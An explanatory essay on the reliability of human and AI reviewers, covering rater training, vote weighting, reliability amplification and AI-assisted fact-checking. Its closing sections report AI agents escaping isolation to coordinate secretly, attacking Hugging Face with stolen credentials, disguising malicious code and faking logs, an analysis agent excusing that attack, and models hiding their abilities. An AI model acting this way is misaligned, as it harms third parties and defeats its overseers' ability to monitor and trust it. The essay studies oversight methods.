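Planted cases measure reviewers' errors and give reviewers a reason to look carefully. They may also help by making problems less rare, because people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

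A moderator who checks a good AI system's decisions is in a similar position, because nearly all the decisions are right. Planting errors makes errors less rare, so it could keep moderators alert as well as test them. This is an inference from a laboratory task, and planting errors would probably also cause more false alarms, since people who expect errors are quicker to report them. Someone also has to invent believable errors and keep them secret, and the method can't test moderators on disputed cases, because those have no settled answer.

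### Clearer criteria and practice

When reviewers interpret a criterion differently, rewriting it takes less work than adding reviewers. General training may not be enough, since the psychiatrists who scored mental health answers still interpreted one criterion differently after a session to align their scales.

Practice can make reviewers much more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool of people had more experience. That 7.6-point gain is larger than the 5.5 points gained by taking a majority vote in the first round. However, the study didn't assign anyone to practise, so the improvement may instead reflect weaker raters dropping out.

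Precise criteria also require ongoing work, because people revise them as they find new kinds of mistakes and may then have to re-evaluate some earlier cases.

### Training people to express preferences

Reward models assume that people choose between two options according to a particular rule. If people use another rule, developers can change the model's assumption or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

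Participants learned a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then saw pairs of short paths and said which they preferred. They could prefer the path that earned more points (a higher *partial return*) or the one that gave up fewer points compared with the best possible play (less *regret*).

The two rules can conflict. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. Path A goes five moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins, for a total of −2 points. Path B goes five moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −5. Path A has the higher partial return, but the vehicle can still finish with 40 points after path B and only 33 after path A. Path B therefore has no regret, and path A has a regret of 7.

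Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

- *Showing the numbers.* People who could see each path's partial return or regret followed that rule significantly more closely than people who saw neither. There were about 40 people in each group.
- *Training.* Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities, and again followed it more closely. When other participants trained in one game and then judged paths in a different one, only the training in partial return carried over. People trained in regret found it harder to focus, and the researchers suspect fatigue.
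- *Changing the question.* Nine people per group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", "Which path reflects better decision-making?" or the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small.

#### Better measurement, or a different measurement?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying values. This claim is easy to defend in their game, because they taught everyone the same scoring system and could check whether a reward model had recovered it. Training people in regret passed that check, since reward models trained on the resulting choices led to near-perfect play more often.

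People trained in partial return followed the rule more closely and gave more uniform answers, but reward models trained on their choices did worse than those trained on the choices of people with no such training. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering the points from partial returns.

Raters have no standard scoring table for judging chatbot answers. If they form their preferences while answering a rating question, a question about immediate outcomes may lead them to value a comforting reply, while one about good decisions may lead them to value a blunt warning. Either question could raise agreement among raters, but the two sets of ratings would train chatbots to behave differently.

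Training reviewers in a set of rules improves measurement when an organisation has already decided what they should assess, such as compliance with a written policy. When the aim is to find out what people value, the training can change those values. An organisation could check for this by training two groups in different rules, building a model from each group's answers, and asking both groups which model behaves better. If each group preferred its own model, the training would probably have changed their values as well as how they expressed them.

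### Weighting or removing reviewers

Equal votes waste information if some reviewers are much better than others. If three reviewers judge independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best reviewer alone. For yes-or-no verdicts where both answers are equally likely to be correct, the best weight for an independent reviewer who is right with probability p is:

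weight = log(p / (1 − p))

This gives weights of about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best reviewer outvotes the other two together.

To weight reviewers by accuracy, the organisation has to know how accurate each one is. Distinguishing a reviewer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time takes more than 500 cases with known answers for each reviewer. With fewer cases, the weights will partly reflect luck.

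Removing reviewers is simpler, but the evidence for it is weak because neither the HealthBench nor the PluriHarms analysis showed that it made the labels more accurate. Removal makes the most sense for reviewers who get clear cases wrong. When reviewers differ in their values, removing the minority produces agreement by excluding that minority's values.

### Discussion before a vote

Discussion can correct an error when one reviewer has noticed something the others missed. A 2018 experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues provides some evidence that discussion improves accuracy. More than 5,000 people in an audience answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, then discussed them in groups of five. The average of the answers agreed on by just four groups was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers.

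Seeing other people's answers may not help by itself. Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that when people learned one another's estimates, the estimates converged but the group did not become more accurate. The groups of five may have done better because they exchanged reasons, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Agreement after discussion is hard to interpret, as evaluations of AI-written text show. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that agreement among experts who scored summaries of news articles rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Between the rounds, the experts rechecked summaries on which they had differed widely, and they could see one another's scores. Some probably corrected real mistakes, and some may have given way to the others.

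Discussion also takes several people's time for each case, so it suits contested cases better than routine ones. Recording each reviewer's verdict before and after the discussion adds little work and lets the layer above see who changed their mind.

### Passing on dissent and reasons

A supervisor who receives only the majority verdict cannot tell which cases need another look. Suppose three independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time. They will disagree on 27% of cases. The majority will be wrong on 2.8% of all cases, and a supervisor who rechecks only the cases where the reviewers disagreed will see 96% of those errors.

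Shared blind spots remove most of this benefit. If all three reviewers are wrong on the same 5% of cases, and each is right 90% of the time overall, the cases where they disagree contain only about 13% of the majority's errors. The supervisor also needs to check some unanimous verdicts, ideally a random sample.

A supervisor can learn more from reviewers' reasons than from a count of their votes, for instance whether the majority's findings conflict with its verdict. But reasons take longer to read, and the ones reviewers give may not be their real ones. It helps if reviewers point to something the supervisor can check, such as the sentence in a post that breaks the rule.

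### Building a steadier overseer from unreliable ones

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way of combining judgements that he called *reliability amplification*. He wanted to build capable AI systems by having many copies of a weaker system work together. If ten copies each handle part of a task, each copy fails 1% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the whole task fails almost 10% of the time. Each round of combining copies would make the system more capable but less reliable, so the process needs a step that restores reliability.

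In Christiano's basic version, three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, and two failed copies always get their way, the chance that the group fails is:

3ε(1 − ε)² × r + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

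Here r is the chance that one failed copy's proposal wins against two sound ones. When ε = 1% and the sound copies cannot recognise a bad proposal, r is one third and the group still fails about 1% of the time. If they recognise bad proposals often enough to halve r, the group fails about 0.5% of the time. If they always reject the bad proposal, it fails 0.03% of the time. The group could then serve as one member of a larger group, which would reduce failures further.

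Voting on actions is harder than repeating a calculation and taking the most common result, because several different actions may be acceptable. Suppose each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one or tell good answers from the bad one, the group's failure rate cannot fall below 1%. On long tasks, when the group adopts one member's plan, the others also have to understand it well enough to continue if that member fails later.

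Christiano's scheme also assumes that each member is unlikely to fail, whatever the question. If each member is wrong 60% of the time on some kind of question, a simple majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time. He treats such questions as a separate problem. The members must also be roughly equal in ability, because one clever bad member could persuade two sound ones to make a mistake.

The proposal concerns AI systems, but the same condition applies to human panels. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. Five independent raters of that accuracy would have produced a majority that was right about 90% of the time. Voting helped much less than that, so the errors were only partly independent. Repeatedly amplifying such a panel would soon stop improving its accuracy, because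 the remaining errors would be the ones the raters share.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a related method for combining several AI models, which favours outputs the models have in common and abstains if their likely outputs don't overlap. Abstaining is often safer than guessing, but the method's guarantees require most of the models to be safe.

### When AI helps the reviewers

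If people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining them could provide some of the independence that human panels lack. Jain and colleagues use the term *complementarity* for cases where people and AI together do better than either alone. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. They measured its confidence by the share of attempts that gave the same verdict.

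The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, although a range of other cut-offs also improved accuracy.

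They then tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work. Only one made raters significantly more accurate on the difficult sentences, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but left out its reasoning and verdict. This raised accuracy from 71.3% without help to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong.

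Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised their accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The best arrangement sent uncertain sentences to a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence, and was right on 91.3% of all sentences. Human reviewers in a lower layer might likewise do better to send up the evidence before their verdict, though this experiment didn't test that.

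Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone. A company that tests an AI assistant on new staff therefore needs to test it again on experienced staff.

#### Harder and more varied tasks

Two studies from 2026 by overlapping teams found much smaller gains. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people and GPT-5-mini on knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception detection. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe actions by AI agents.

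| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people, without help | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Choosing between them by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% | On average, 0.3 points below the better of the two |

The result from Shi and colleagues is surprising because people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%. Human errors also overlapped less with the AI's than a second AI model's errors did (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.60). The difficulty was knowing when to trust the person. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which cases people should decide.

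In both studies, help from AI mostly led people to adopt its correct answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, when the help offered three possible answers with reasons, people corrected 20.6% of the AI's errors, down from 36.7% without help. When the help instead split the task into parts and filled in the ones the AI was confident about, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Yet overall human accuracy hardly changed with the first form (61.7% against 62.5%), because people also copied more right answers. On these 3,957 items, they lost over 200 corrections that the AI could not have made itself. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would miss this loss. Performance at spotting unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues warn that their group comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences, but the results point in the same direction as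 those Jain and colleagues found when they showed people the AI's reasoning and verdict.

### Could an AI predict the committee's verdict?

People may eventually add too little to be worth consulting. When Jain and Bridgers (2024) introduced their work in a December 2024 post, a commenter called Charlie disputed their claim that people are by definition the more accurate judges of human values. He argued that people contradict themselves and that their conclusions change with how a question is framed or what they have recently read. He thought it a mistake to rely mainly on human accuracy, and that an AI should instead learn "a notion of human values that's robust to our inconsistency and disagreement."

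Charlie also argued that a capable enough AI could predict a committee of people, because a committee is a physical system. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say about its proposal and use the prediction as its feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. He added that real meetings give an AI more opportunity to manipulate people than a prediction inside its own decision process would.

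Writing for her co-authors, Sophie Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues accept that people could do less if tests showed the AI predicting well, but think people must still run those tests and repeat them as values change. An AI might also learn to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. They suggest gathering better evidence of people's values than quick ratings, for example by having carefully chosen participants deliberate over a set of rules for an AI. The participants' disagreements with the AI's draft could reveal values it had missed.

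Bridgers is right that testing is needed, but even an AI that correctly predicted 300 verdicts in a row could have a true error rate as high as 1%. The test would also cover only cases like those 300, while an AI would most need a committee's view on new kinds of cases.

Charlie's worry about inconsistency also applies to his own proposal. If a committee would decide differently after a different opening speech, the AI has to choose which version of the meeting to predict. Someone must decide which conditions are fair, which is itself a value judgement. Having the AI predict committees' decisions could reduce the number of meetings, but people would still need to set the conditions and check the results.

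### Steady and unsteady AI judges

An AI judge can give the same score every time and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares the scores that two small language models and nine people gave to 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. One model gave the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% of answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the people's average, and were 23 and 10 points too high on average. The nine people agreed with one another almost perfectly, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap.

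Other AI judges give inconsistent verdicts on the same case. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of three models three times on the same comparisons of chatbot conversations. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Developers can make a model's verdicts more repeatable by turning off the randomness in its answers, but this slightly lowered accuracy when the models checked summaries for factual errors.

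| Model checking summaries | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | Random element off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority voting raised accuracy by one to three points. A majority vote of three independent judges, each as accurate as Qwen 3, would have been right about 89% of the time, so most of Qwen 3's errors recurred from run to run. Current models are well ahead of all the ones tested here and may score better. Newer judges still need testing on cases with known answers, and Wu's tests are a reason to add some pressure to see whether the judge gives way.

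### Checking the tools that check the agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills in which they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research tried to find out what had happened.

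The team spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not read it all, so they used other AI agents to search and summarise it. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the team used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher usage limit.

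The investigators then had to check their own analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to catch these mistakes. They checked what they could by hand, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and short extracts were hard to understand out of context. The investigators therefore often had to defer to the agents.

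The agents' summaries were also sometimes too lenient. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the first analysis agent did not clearly say that this was malicious. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. One reason it gave was that the attacker had approval from "the board", which, as Semafor points out, was the message board where the agents were plotting together.

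In this rare observed case of several layers of review, the second layer made the first one's error worse. Both analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific evidence that its analysis agents lied, but could not rule it out. The records were not fully reliable either, because the attacking agents had faked some logged commands in about 7% of the transcripts. METR judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible without AI in the time available.

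Hall and Thompson responded by testing AI auditors on a large set of transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of transcripts without misconduct, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases where a model hid its abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable when catching nearly every case is vital, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

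The estimate is less reliable when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain hidden abilities. An auditor with those error rates will flag 80 of them, along with 495 transcripts without hidden abilities. People then need to read 575 transcripts instead of 10,000, but they will miss 20 that contain hidden abilities. Because the auditor's error rates are known, the organisation can work backwards from the 575 flags to the true rate of 1%. But if the auditor actually flags 6% of transcripts without hidden abilities and the organisation assumes 5%, it will calculate a rate of 2.3%. People therefore need to read a random sample of the organisation's own transcripts, including ones the auditor did not flag, before relying on the estimate.
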